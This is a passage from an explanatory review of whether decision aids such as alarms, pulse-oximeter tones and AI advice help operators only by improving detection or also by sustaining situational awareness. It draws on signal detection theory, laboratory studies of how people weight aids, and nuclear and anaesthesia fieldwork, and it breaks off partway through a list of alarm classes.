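# Do decision aids help only by improving detection, or also by keeping operators aware?

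## The question and the terms it uses

A decision aid is a device or program that gives a person advice, a cue or a warning but leaves the decision to them. Examples include collision warnings in cockpits, alarms in power-station control rooms and software that marks suspicious areas on medical scans. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, call the person who uses an aid the operator, whether that person flies an aircraft, gives an anaesthetic or reads scans. They usually judge an aid by how well it distinguishes cases that need attention from those that do not. It is less clear whether that standard captures all of an aid's effects on the operator, good and bad. This question matters to anyone deciding whether an aid is worth installing.

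The pulse oximeter, which is standard equipment in operating theatres, clips to a patient's finger, ear or toe and measures heart rate and oxygen saturation, the share of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. It beeps with each pulse, at a pitch that drops as saturation drops, and sounds an alarm when saturation falls past a set limit. The alarm signals an event, while the beeps keep the anaesthetist informed of the patient's heart rate and saturation even when nothing is wrong. *Design and Evaluation of a New Auditory Display for the Pulse Oximeter* (Paterson, Sanderson and colleagues, 2019) cites research in which anaesthetists looked at the monitor's screen for only about 5 to 30% of an operation, so they depend heavily on what they hear.

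An alarm can be correct and still come too late to be useful. Watson, Russell and Sanderson (2000), in *Ecological Interface Design for Anaesthesia Monitoring*, observed 42 operations at an Australian hospital and counted 1,358 alarm sounds, of which 3.4% led the anaesthetist to act on the patient's condition. In one operation, the patient's heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation and breathing began to fall quickly. The alarms detected this correctly, but the anaesthetist had already noticed the trend and had a finger ready to silence them before they sounded.

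Paterson and colleagues asked 100 people without clinical training to follow a simulated patient's saturation by ear while checking arithmetic, with theatre noise and pop music in the background. One group heard the beeps and an alarm that sounded when saturation fell to 89%, and the other heard only the alarm. The alarm-only group was slower and less accurate at noticing when saturation left the normal range of 97 to 100%, and worse at judging its current value. Part of this difference follows from the design, since no sound marked the fall from 97% to 96% for the alarm-only group. But any alarm with a single limit has the same weakness, because listeners have to guess what is happening on either side of the limit.

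Meyer and Kuchar, two engineers who first studied detection, raised the question of what such differences are worth. In *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020), they calculated how much a two-valued aid, such as an alarm that is either on or off, can add to an operator's ability to detect something. Their results were mostly discouraging. An operator with an aid often does little better than the better of the two would alone, and an operator who gives the aid too much or too little weight can do worse than with no aid.

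Meyer and Kuchar closed by cautioning that an aid may serve purposes other than detection, such as helping the operator maintain situational awareness. An aid may also add to the operator's workload and make the job harder, even if it raises overall sensitivity. Or it may supply information for less effort than getting it elsewhere would take, in which case even a rather poor detector could be worth having. Their calculations include none of these effects. They also wrote that an aid that does not improve detection has to provide "some other benefit that must be clearly specified", which puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that benefit. They offered little evidence themselves that aids do more than detect, citing only a study of monitoring in nuclear power plants.

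### Signals, noise and d'

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of deciding whether a signal is present when the evidence is noisy. The signal can be a tumour on an X-ray, a lie in an interview or a failing airway. Noise is anything else that produces similar evidence, such as a patient moving the finger an oximeter is clipped to. A detector, either a person or a device, answers yes or no. If the signal is present, a yes is a hit and a no is a miss. If the signal is absent, a yes is a false alarm and a no is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of cases with a signal that get a yes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of cases without a signal that get a yes.

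The theory explains these rates in terms of the amount of evidence each case gives the detector. Signal cases give more evidence on average than noise cases, but the amount varies within each kind, and the two ranges overlap. The detector says yes whenever the evidence exceeds a fixed amount, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the difference between the average evidence in signal cases and in noise cases, divided by the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread). A d' of zero means that the detector cannot tell signal from noise.

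Nobody can look inside an operator and read off these averages, but the two rates are enough to recover d':

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Take a detector with 69% hits and 31% false alarms. On a bell curve, 69% of cases lie below a point half a standard deviation above the average, so z(0.69) is about 0.5. By symmetry, z(0.31) is about −0.5. d' is the difference, 0.5 − (−0.5), or about 1. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the example of a better detector with the same false-alarm rate (30.85% before rounding) and a hit rate of 93.32%, which has a d' of 2.

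Moving the criterion changes both rates but not d'. The rows below all describe one detector with a d' of 1, and they differ only in how much evidence it needs to report a signal.

| Criterion, in standard deviations above the noise average | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 1 | 50% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 7% |

A hit rate is therefore close to meaningless without its false-alarm rate. An aid that helps radiologists find more tumours may have made them better at telling tumours from other tissue, or it may only have made them more willing to say yes. Psychologists meet the same ambiguity in the vigilance decrement, the tendency of people who watch for rare targets to catch fewer of them as time passes. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* that a loss of sensitivity would raise false alarms while a stricter criterion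 would lower them, so the false-alarm rate should show which has occurred. In many vigilance tasks, however, people make almost no false alarms to begin with, so a stricter criterion could barely lower the rate.

The measure is independent of the criterion only if the evidence follows a bell curve with the same spread in both kinds of case. Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal spread particularly suspect, and researchers cannot check it from yes-or-no answers alone.

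The best criterion depends on how bad each kind of error is and on the base rate, which is the share of cases that contain a signal. If the detector with 69% hits and 31% false alarms is given 1,000 cases, 500 of them with a signal, it raises 500 alarms, and 345 are correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 cases contain a signal, it raises about 314 alarms, and about 7 are correct. Its d' has not changed, but 98% of its alarms are now false. If a miss were only as bad as a false alarm, the best policy at that base rate would be to raise an alarm only when the evidence was at least 99 times likelier under signal than under noise, and a detector this weak would almost never get evidence that strong. Designers accept many false alarms because they think a miss is far worse.

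An oximeter alarm limit of 90% oxygen saturation suits operating theatres, where patients can lose their airway suddenly and an expert stands ready to act. *A critical assessment of monitoring practices, patient deterioration, and alarm fatigue* reports that general wards adopted the device with the same limit in 1999. Patients there set off false alarms by moving, and true alarms when their breathing paused during sleep and then resumed on its own.

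In the rest of this report, "sensitivity" always means d'. In medicine, the sensitivity of a test is its hit rate, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it correctly clears. An alarm that went off in 95% of emergencies and in 95% of uneventful cases would have a medical sensitivity of 95% but a d' of zero.

Meyer and Kuchar treat the aid and its operator as two detectors that examine the same case. The operator should require less evidence before reporting a signal when the aid indicates one, and more when it does not. The size of that shift is the weighting the operator gives the aid. The combined sensitivity is the d' of a single detector that would perform as well as the two together. Meyer and Kuchar give a short formula that estimates its maximum from the d' of the aid and the d' of the operator.

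### Situational awareness and workload

Detection theory deals with one yes-or-no question at a time, whereas situational awareness is a continuously updated understanding of a whole situation. The standard definition comes from Mica Endsley. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) sets out her model, which has three levels: perceiving what is going on, comprehending what it means and projecting what will come next. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* applies these levels to anaesthesia, and the oximeter can illustrate each of them.

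- Perception: the anaesthetist hears the pitch of the beeps falling.
- Comprehension: the anaesthetist works out why. A sudden fall suggests a disconnected breathing circuit or a tube that has slipped too far down, according to the review *Pulse Oximetry*, while a gradual one points to partial collapse of the lung.
- Projection: the anaesthetist estimates where saturation will be in a few minutes, and calls for help or prepares equipment before the patient needs it.

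A limit alarm on its own contributes mainly to perception, since it sounds the same whether oxygen saturation fell to the limit quickly or slowly. Perception may still be the level where help matters most. *Situation Awareness-Oriented Patient Monitoring with Visual Patient Technology* cites research that traces up to 80% of adverse events in anaesthesia to a lack of situational awareness, with failures of perception as the largest group at 42%. These figures need some caution, because whoever classifies an adverse event already knows that it ended badly, and some researchers dispute whether "lost awareness" explains an error or merely renames it.

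Workload is the mental effort that the operator's tasks demand at a given time. It is easy to confuse with awareness because the two often change together. *Situation Awareness as a Predictor of Performance*, a study of air traffic controllers, notes that most researchers treat them as distinct, and experimenters measure them separately. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) measured both in people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task and found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose.

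An aid that lightens the work does not necessarily improve awareness, because staying aware is itself work. *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* argues, as its central thesis, that a crew has to attend and draw inferences to know the state of the aircraft, and that this effort should be counted in the crew's workload. An aid could therefore save effort by removing the activity that kept operators informed. It could also save effort by making the same information easier to take in, as the beeps do for an anaesthetist whose eyes are on the patient. A workload questionnaire might give the same score in both cases.

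### Three meanings of "in isolation"

When critics say a study tested an aid "in isolation", they may mean that it left out the user, the user's other tasks or the passage of time. A study can include one of these and still leave out the others.

Testing an aid without its user means scoring its output against the truth, which gives its standalone accuracy. *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit* cites studies in which 85 to 99% of hospital alarms required no immediate clinical intervention, but that count doesn't directly show how accurate or useful the alarms were. One anaesthetist told Watson and colleagues that he or she knew the blood-pressure alarm would sound again, because the pressure was already dropping and the drugs took a while to act. That alarm was accurate but redundant. The oximeter's beeps are hard to score without a user because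 they don't give a yes-or-no output, so hits and false alarms can be counted only once a listener makes a judgement.

Other experiments include a user but give that user only one task. In earlier work by Paterson and colleagues, listeners sat in a quiet room and only judged saturation. The group named this as a limitation, since anaesthetists have many other tasks and noise in theatres averages 51 to 75 decibels. The effect of an aid that frees or demands attention shows only when another task needs that attention. So the group added the arithmetic task and, in a second experiment, a further task in which participants listened for spoken keywords. It compared the standard sound with an enhanced one, which adds a tremor and then a sharper timbre to the beeps as saturation falls. The 53 participants, 25 of them anaesthetists, caught 87% of the moves into or out of the normal range with the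 enhanced sound and 57% with the standard one, and took 2.4 seconds rather than 8.7. The advantage of the more informative tone therefore did not depend on undivided attention. There was less evidence for other designs. *Advanced patient monitoring displays* (Sanderson, Watson and Russell, 2005) reviewed visual displays that combine several measurements and found that their benefits under heavy multitasking were still unknown.

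Short tests do not show how people change as they get used to an aid. Work on alarm settings in intensive care links exposure to alarms that call for no action with slower responses to alarms, a habit that takes more than an afternoon to form. Watson and colleagues calculated that removing the limit alarms for oxygen and breathing would have cut the alarm sounds in their 42 operations from 1,358 to 710. They warned that the real result could differ, because anaesthetists without those alarms might monitor their patients quite differently. The third experiment by Paterson and colleagues came closer to practice than most. It put 20 consultant anaesthetists in a simulated theatre, gave them other vital signs to follow and interrupted them in person and by telephone. Although its 20-minute scenarios were long enough to test a sound, they were too short to change how the anaesthetists worked.

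## The case that an aid is a second detector

On the detection view, a decision aid contributes only evidence. A signal is more probable when the alarm sounds and less probable when it stays silent. For a given base rate, the aid's hit rate and false-alarm rate determine the size of both changes. The operator also has evidence from looking at the patient or the scan. Before a hospital or an airline buys the aid, anyone who knows how good the two sources are can work out the best way to combine them and predict how many errors will remain.

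The argument for counting only improved detection is that an operator's yes-or-no answer depends only on the evidence and the criterion for saying yes. If an aid's output is unrelated to whether a signal is present, an operator who makes the best possible use of it will ignore it, so at best the aid does no harm. Anyone who believes that an aid works in some other way should still be able to show more hits or fewer false alarms.

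Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied this reasoning to automated factories, flight decks and power plant control rooms. In each, an automatic monitor watches a process and alerts a person, who examines the data, confirms or rejects the alert and acts. Engineers usually set the alarm's threshold to give the alarm alone the best hit and false-alarm rates. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting does not give the best performance for the alarm and the operator together.

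An alarm that acts alone has to account for the consequences of errors. If misses are very serious, it has to sound on weak evidence. When an operator checks the alerts, the operator can weigh those consequences, and the alarm is more useful with its threshold set to give the operator the most information. Sorkin and Woods also found that the performance of the whole system depended heavily on how the operator monitored, and they expected large gains from setting alarms with the operator's workload in mind. The detection view has therefore included workload from early on, but as an influence on how people check alerts, not as a benefit or harm in itself.

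### Two criteria instead of one

In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) describe Robinson and Sorkin's (1985) contingent criterion model as the usual account of how people work with yes-or-no aids. In this model, the aid judges the case first, and the operator then applies one of two criteria, depending on the aid's output.

The right criteria follow from the rule for an unaided operator. That operator should say yes when the evidence is at least β times likelier under signal than under noise, where p is the base rate:

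$$\beta = \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

An alert changes the probability that a signal is present, so the operator should replace the base rate with the new probability. Bayes' theorem gives the result in terms of the aid's hit rate H and false-alarm rate F:

$$\beta_{\text{alert}} = \beta \times \frac{F}{H} \qquad\qquad \beta_{\text{silence}} = \beta \times \frac{1-F}{1-H}$$

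Dividing the natural logarithm of β by the operator's d' converts β to a position on the scale of evidence. Zero on this scale is midway between the noise average and the signal average.

Meyer and Kuchar work through an example in which the operator and the aid both have a d' of 1 and a false alarm costs half as much as a miss. Their figures imply that half of the cases contain a signal, so β is 0.5 and the unaided operator's best cutoff is ln 0.5, or −0.693. The aid's cutoff is −0.3, which gives it a hit rate of 78.8% and a false-alarm rate of 42.1%.

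- After an alert, β becomes 0.5 × 0.421/0.788, or about 0.267, and the operator's cutoff moves down to −1.321. Fairly weak evidence is now enough for a yes.
- After silence, β becomes 0.5 × 0.579/0.212, or about 1.37, and the cutoff moves up to 0.313.

In 1,000 such cases, 500 of them with a signal, the unaided operator would miss about 58 signals and raise about 288 false alarms. With the aid and the two cutoffs, the operator would miss about 59 and raise about 227. Combined sensitivity rises from 1 to 1.3, and nearly all of the benefit is fewer false alarms. The aid reduces false alarms even though it gives an alert in 42% of the cases without a signal, because the absence of an alert is also evidence, and the operator can then require stronger evidence before reporting a signal.

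In the same example, given the weights assigned to misses and false alarms, an alarm acting alone would do best with a cutoff of −0.693. If the designer gave the aid that cutoff, the operator and the aid together would reach a d' of about 1.28 instead of 1.30. The loss is tiny here, but it grows when the two weights differ more, because the best cutoff for the alarm alone then lies further from the most informative one.

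The distance between the two criteria, measured in the logarithm of β, depends only on the aid's hit and false-alarm rates. In the example it is about 1.63, whatever the base rate, the consequences of errors or the operator's own ability. A designer can therefore calculate how much weight an operator should give the aid without knowing anything about the operator, and an experimenter can compare that figure with the weight people actually give it.

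### How much a two-valued aid can add

The best case is an aid that shares its evidence in full. An operator who could see exactly how strong the aid's evidence was, and who weighted each source in proportion to its sensitivity, would reach

$$d'_{\max} = \sqrt{d_H^2 + d_A^2}$$

where the subscripts stand for the human and the aid. Two detectors with a d' of 1 would together reach 1.41. A two-valued alarm can't deliver that much, because evidence that only just passes its threshold produces the same output as overwhelming evidence.

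To find what a two-valued aid can deliver, Meyer and Kuchar took many pairs of sensitivities, calculated the operator's two best criteria for a given alarm threshold, and then moved the threshold until the combined d' was as high as it could go. They fitted a simple formula to the results:

$$d'_{\text{combined}} \approx \sqrt{d_H^2 + d_A^2 - 0.3\,d_H\,d_A}$$

The formula closely fits the computed values, with a correlation of 0.998. *Calculating Optimal d' for Aided Conditions*, a supplement that derives the same quantities for an experiment, states that the formula assumes the designer has chosen the aid's cutoff to maximise aided performance. According to Sorkin and Woods's account of usual practice, most alarms don't meet this condition.

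The table is for an operator with a d' of 1. Its last two columns convert sensitivity into the share of correct answers, assuming that signals are present half the time and that misses and false alarms are equally bad.

| Aid's d' | Upper bound | Computed by Meyer and Kuchar | Simple formula | Accuracy of the better detector alone | Best accuracy together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.12 | about 1.08 | 1.05 | 69.1% | 70.5% |
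| 1 | 1.41 | about 1.3 | 1.30 | 69.1% | 74.2% |
| 2 | 2.24 | about 2.06 | 2.10 | 84.1% | 84.8% |

Combining two detectors helps most when they are about equally sensitive, and even then the gain is only five percentage points. An aid half as sensitive as the operator adds little over one percentage point. When the aid is twice as sensitive as the operator, the operator adds almost nothing, and an organisation that cared only about detection might question paying for both. The same aid can be more sensitive than one operator and less sensitive than another, so a single figure for its value means little without a figure for the operator's skill.

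When an aid is very weak, with a d' less than 0.3 times the operator's, the formula wrongly gives a combined sensitivity below the operator's own. An operator who uses the aid optimally can't do worse than they would alone, because they can always ignore it. The error is about 1% at most, but the full calculation is better for assessing a weak aid.

Meyer and Kuchar state six assumptions:

- The operator and the organisation gain and lose by the same outcomes.
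- Those gains and losses do not depend on whether the aid gave an alert.
- The evidence follows bell curves with equal spread, and an alert does not change them.
- Events are independent over time.
- When the true state is known, the operator's evidence and the aid's evidence are unrelated.
- The answer is yes or no.

Several of these assumptions are doubtful in the settings where people use alarms. A radiologist who dismisses a correct alert may face more blame than one who misses the same tumour unaided, which would violate the second. A patient whose oxygen saturation is falling now will probably have low saturation a minute later, which violates the fourth. Under the third, an alert can't change the operator's own d' by making the operator look harder, but Meyer and Kuchar mention an experiment by Papastavrou and Lehto whose data suggested that it may. Meyer and Kuchar single out the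 fifth assumption as a reason to think their estimates are too high, because aids and operators often look at the same things.

### How a valid aid can lower performance

The figures so far are for an operator who gives the aid exactly the weight it deserves. The next table varies only how good the operator believes the aid to be. The operator has a d' of 1, and the aid has a d' of 0.5 and is neutral between yes and no. The aid is valid, and its evidence is independent of the operator's. Signals are present half the time, and misses and false alarms are equally bad.

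| What the operator does | Combined d' | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 1.00 | 69.1% |
| Weights it correctly | 1.08 | 70.5% |
| Treats it as if its d' were 1 | 1.01 | 69.4% |
| Treats it as if its d' were 1.5 | 0.86 | 66.7% |
| Always does what it indicates | 0.50 | 59.9% |

An operator can gain at most 0.08 from this aid but can lose as much as 0.5. Operators who assume the aid is as good a detector as they are lose nearly all of the benefit, and if they assume it is better, they do worse than with no aid. This can happen even if they examine each case as closely as before.

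With a strong aid, the danger is that the operator gives it too little weight. If the aid has a d' of 2 and the operator makes only half of the warranted shift between the two criteria, the pair reaches about 1.86, less than the aid alone. Meyer and Kuchar conclude that adding an operator can harm a good aid. Pairs of similar sensitivity are safe from this kind of loss because, at worst, bad weighting leaves the decision to one of two equally good detectors. Designers therefore have most reason to worry about weighting when the aid and the operator differ widely in sensitivity, which is also when combining them offers the least gain.

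### How people weight aids in experiments

Psychologists had known since the 1960s that people move their criteria too little when base rates or costs change, which is called "sluggish beta". The same thing happens with aids. Meyer and Kuchar describe a 1974 experiment by Ingleby in which people listened for a sound while a visual cue indicated whether it had probably occurred. The listeners' criteria differed with and without the cue, but by less than they should have. When the cue was highly valid, however, they seemed to pay less attention to the sound and rely on the cue, even though the sound was still easier to distinguish from noise than the cue was.

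Two experiments from 2001 used simulated production plants. In *Use of warnings in an attentionally demanding detection task* (Maltz and Meyer, 2001), participants saw a flashed number that indicated a temperature and decided whether to continue or halt production. They earned rewards for producing while the system was intact and incurred heavy penalties for producing at dangerous temperatures. A green or red cue of varying quality gave them a second indication of whether to halt. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001) gave students a similar task and also varied how close the warning was to what they were judging. In both experiments, participants gave more weight to better warnings, but generally less weight than an optimal operator would.

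Results for uninformative warnings vary more than later summaries suggest. Meyer's students improved with practice but kept responding to worthless warnings until the end of the experiment, and they found the warning hardest to ignore when it was built into the display they had to read. Maltz and Meyer's participants tended to ignore worthless cues, although having cues changed how much risk they took. Meyer and Kuchar later said that participants in both experiments kept responding, which describes Meyer's students better than Maltz and Meyer's participants. People can evidently give weight to a worthless aid, but these two experiments don't establish that they usually do.

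Bartlett and McCarley found more evidence that people give good aids too little weight. They asked participants to judge whether an image of random dots was mostly blue or mostly orange, when the true mix was 52 to 48. Each participant judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid whose d' was 3. The experimenters told participants that the aid was right 93% of the time and, after every image, whether their own answer was correct. The three experiments had 113 participants, five of whom were excluded from the analysis for poor unaided performance. Across the experiments, the aid raised the hit rate from about 82% to 90% and lowered the false-alarm rate from about 14% to 9%, a gain in d' of 0.54.

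To judge whether 0.54 was high or low, Bartlett and McCarley calculated what seven strategies would have achieved with the same aid and the same unaided ability.

| Strategy | How it combines the two judgements | Predicted d' minus observed d' |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Averages both sets of graded evidence, weighted by sensitivity | +1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | Averages both sets of graded evidence equally | +0.92 |
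| Optimal contingent criterion | Uses the two best criteria, one after each output | +0.69 |
| No/no rule | Answers no only if both judge no | +0.46 |
| Best decides | Leaves every decision to the more sensitive of the two | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | Settles disagreements in the aid's favour 93% of the time | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | Settles disagreements at random | −0.27 |

Participants clearly beat only the coin flip. Since most of them were less sensitive than the aid, the "best decides" row shows that they would have done better on average by copying the aid's answer every time. The loss arose because they shifted their criteria in the right direction but a little under half as far as the evidence warranted. After a yes from the aid, the average criterion was −0.54 when it should have been −1.19, and after a no it was 0.60 when it should have been 1.19.

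Bartlett and McCarley could not establish that participants were adjusting a criterion. A model in which people sometimes defer to the aid and sometimes ignore it, regardless of how sure they are of their own judgement, fitted the data equally well. They preferred the criterion account because the deferral model fitted only by assuming that people had no common tendency. The contingent criterion model is therefore better supported as a standard for measuring performance than as a description of what operators do. They recommend the probability-matching figure as a rough guide for designers who need a forecast.

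In two of the three experiments the aid also displayed a number showing how strong its evidence was. An operator who used this number well could have performed better than is possible with a plain yes or no. The number made no detectable difference, as d' rose by 0.48 and 0.58 with it and by 0.55 without it. A points system that rewarded correct answers also made no detectable difference. Bartlett and McCarley then varied how the aid expressed its judgement, in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, and people used the aid inefficiently with every format. Bartlett's doctoral thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), lists the formats, which included confidence ratings, likelihood ratios and verbal descriptions.

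*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* reports a replication of this pattern with X-ray images of luggage instead of coloured dots. Participants looked for a knife, again with a 93% reliable aid. The pattern may be specific to machines, however. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, compared people working with an aid and people working in pairs, and found that the pairs combined their judgements much more efficiently.

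The last experiment in Bartlett's thesis gave participants an aid that was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Only the two better aids improved performance. Yet participants used the worst aid most efficiently and the best aid least efficiently, relative to the best performance possible with each. A neutral aid that is right 60% of the time has a d' of about 0.5, so it could add at most 0.06 to the d' of someone whose unaided d' is about 2, which was typical in the earlier experiments with this task. The best response is to almost ignore such an aid, so people who pay too little attention to every aid will use this one nearly optimally by accident.

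*Leaving money on the table* (2025) extends this result to 127 people, varying task difficulty and the aid's reliability between them. Their performance fell furthest short of the optimum when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when an aid can help most. Participants did not rely on the aid more when it was more reliable or when the task was harder.

The laboratory sessions were short (about 45 minutes in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments), so the results may not apply to an operator who has worked with the same alarm for ten years. Still, they make it unsafe to assume that an aid will deliver its calculated benefit. They also complicate Meyer and Kuchar's summary that people give useless aids too much weight and good aids too little. Repeated findings support the claim about good aids, but the claim about useless aids rests largely on Meyer's students, and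 the participants with the 60% aid behaved more sensibly than it would suggest.

### When the operator and the aid share evidence

All of these calculations assume that the operator and the aid make their errors independently. This was true in the dot experiments because a random-number generator produced the aid's evidence. It is not guaranteed when a radiologist and a program examine the same scan.

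*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much independent evidence can help. A disease affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. Two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. But if the AI system was trained to read the same X-ray in the same way as the doctor, and so flags exactly the same patients, its flag adds nothing and the probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who mistook that flag for independent confirmation would still put the probability at 83.1%.

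That mistake, called correlation neglect, is treating two sources as independent when they share evidence, and so counting the shared evidence twice. Amin and colleagues picture the evidence as a pool of separate cues, some of which only the person has, some only the AI, and some both. The overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. A later paper by the same group, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), applies the idea to yes-or-no decisions.

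Overlap reduces what even a perfect operator can gain. In the model of Kong and colleagues, if the person and the AI have equal sensitivity d' and an overlap of λ, the best they can do together is

$$d'_{\text{combined}} = d' \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\lambda}}$$

As before, two detectors that each have a d' of 1 reach a combined d' of 1.41 if they share no cues. They reach 1.15 if they share half of their cues and stay at 1 if they share all of them. These figures are for an AI that passes on all of its evidence, so a plain alert would add less.

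Correlation neglect can turn this shrunken gain into a loss. Kong and colleagues prove that when a person fully trusts the AI but ignores the overlap, a sufficiently weak AI makes decisions worse whenever the overlap exceeds one half. The loss can be small. If a person has a d' of 1 and an AI with a d' of 0.5 shares 90% of its cues with the person, perfect use of the AI would leave d' at about 1.00, and double counting lowers it to about 0.96. Among AIs weak enough to cause a loss, a somewhat better one can do more harm than a worse one, because it gives the person more shared evidence to count twice.

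Low trust partly offsets the mistake, because someone who discounts the AI's contribution also discounts the part they would otherwise have counted twice. Kong and colleagues therefore conclude that full trust is not always the right target. This makes the sluggish criteria seen in the laboratory look slightly more reasonable. The participants who judged dots had an independent aid and were wrong to discount it so heavily. But people whose sources usually overlap might be right to be wary of a second opinion, and they could bring that habit to an experiment.

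Kong and colleagues estimated trust and overlap using data from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw the response of a language model, either GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and answered again. Across the 2,199 pairs of answers analyzed, accuracy rose from 61% to 82%, but the workers gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight that an optimal user would.

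| Model | Accuracy of the model alone | Accuracy of workers with the model | Estimated overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 85.1% | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 78.7% | 79.5% | 0.13 |

Workers with GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone, much as the participants with the 93% aid did worse than their aid. Double counting can't have been the main cause, because the overlap was small, ranging from close to zero in moral reasoning to about 0.20 in mathematics. Low trust explains more of the shortfall. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that settled each disagreement by choosing the answer more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the model's accuracy on that question. The rule raised accuracy with GPT-4o by 2.6 percentage points.

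With Llama-3.1-8b, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the real workers. Kong and colleagues suggest that the workers could read the model's answer and judge its reasoning, while the rule used only two numbers. This complicates any analysis that reduces advice to a signal of a certain strength. The detection view can, in principle, count the reasoning as evidence, but a d' calculated from the model's final answers will leave it out.

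ChatBench also shows that how well a team seems to perform depends on what it is compared with. Workers with GPT-4o did far better than workers without it, but worse than GPT-4o alone. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Kong and colleagues cite as background to their model, found that combinations of people and AI performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. A combination can fall short of that standard and still do much better than the unaided person. The finding is roughly what one would expect from Meyer and Kuchar's calculations. When the partners differ in ability, even perfect weighting of their judgments gains very little over the better partner alone, and most errors in weighting lose more than that. The AI systems in the studies date from 2024 or before, so the average doesn't show how current systems compare with people. But the same reasoning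 about combining judgments applies to newer systems, and it implies that as an AI pulls further ahead of its user, the user can improve the combined result less and worsen it more.

Amin and colleagues state the detection view in its most general form. They prove that, for a broad class of ways to score errors, the benefit of an AI's advice equals the value of the new information it contains minus a penalty for using that information badly. If the penalty is larger than the value, the advice does harm. The proof doesn't assume bell curves or two-valued alerts, so it covers written explanations as well as alarms. But it does assume that the person has the same evidence with the advice as without it. An aid that led its operator to look at different things, or to stop looking, would change that evidence, and the equation has no term for this.

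## The case that an aid also keeps operators aware

A control-room operator or an anaesthetist keeps track of what a complex system is doing and what it should do next, and updates that understanding as readings come in. Such operators rarely just wait for a single signal. On the awareness view, aids help with this work as well as with detection. An alarm can reveal a fault that nobody had noticed, but it can also confirm that an action took effect, remind the operator to check something, or lead the operator to look at a reading sooner. Amin and colleagues' equation leaves out this last effect.

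Much of the support for this view comes from researchers who watched people at work. They recorded people using aids in ways that a laboratory task would never reveal, but they had no comparison group working without the aids.

### What nuclear operators do with their displays

Mumaw, Roth and colleagues (2000), in *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant than meets the eye*, which Meyer and Kuchar cite, concluded that monitoring a nuclear control room during normal operation is closer to solving a problem than to keeping watch. The work seems to be a typical vigilance task, with quiet displays and rare, subtle changes, but they found that the background was noisy and that the difficulty lay in picking out the findings that mattered and following them up.

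The team worked at two Canadian plants. According to a talk by Roth, one had an older control room with almost nothing but hard-wired analogue instruments, and the other had a newer one. *Operator monitoring during normal operations*, a conference paper on the fieldwork, puts its scale at 27 operators and more than 200 hours of observation and interviews. Despite the difference in technology, operators at both plants adapted the interface in similar ways:

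- They made important information stand out, or removed changes that meant nothing.
- They created information that the designers had not intended the interface to give.
- They off-loaded some of their thinking onto the interface.

Alarms can serve all of these purposes. Suppose an operator is filling a tank, which will take 40 minutes, while nearby maintenance keeps triggering an unrelated alarm. Silencing that alarm removes meaningless change. Lowering the tank's high-level limit to the level the operator wants creates a new alarm, which now means the tank is ready rather than that something is wrong. The operator also no longer has to keep the tank in mind.

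An evaluator who scored the tank alarm as a fault detector would record a false alarm, even though it did exactly what the operator wanted. A defender of the detection view could fairly reply that the alarm detects a different event, and that the evaluator should have scored it against that event. But then operators partly decide what counts as a signal, and they may decide differently from one hour to the next, so nobody could calculate the alarm's value from its design alone.

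A follow-up study, *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations*, covered 11 operators for about 88 hours at a plant with more automation and more computer displays. These operators regulated their own workload to keep it manageable. Their computer-based control room also required them to know more about the interface. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission found evidence that the work of adapting an interface, including retrieving information and arranging displays, can distract operators from running the plant and make them worse at it.

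The fieldwork shows that operators use their interfaces for more than catching faults, but not whether or how much this helps, because the researchers did not compare crews who made these adaptations with crews who could not. Some of the adaptations may also compensate for poor design. If the alarms in a control room did not sound during routine maintenance, nobody would need to silence them, so better detection would have removed the need for the workaround. Experienced people can also be attached to a habit that does them no good. Meyer and Kuchar asked for a clearly specified benefit, and the fieldwork provides several candidates of unknown size.

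### Alarms that lead to no action

In an operating theatre, an observer can record what the anaesthetist does after each alarm. Seagull and Sanderson (2001), in *Anesthesia alarms in context*, did this for four types of surgery: laparoscopic (keyhole surgery on the abdomen), arthroscopic (keyhole surgery on a joint), cardiac and intracranial. They followed each operation from induction, when the patient goes under, through maintenance to emergence, when the patient wakes. They sorted the alarms into four classes:

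- alarms that required a corrective response
- alarms that were the intended result of a decision, as might happen when an anaesthetist deliberately disconnects a sensor
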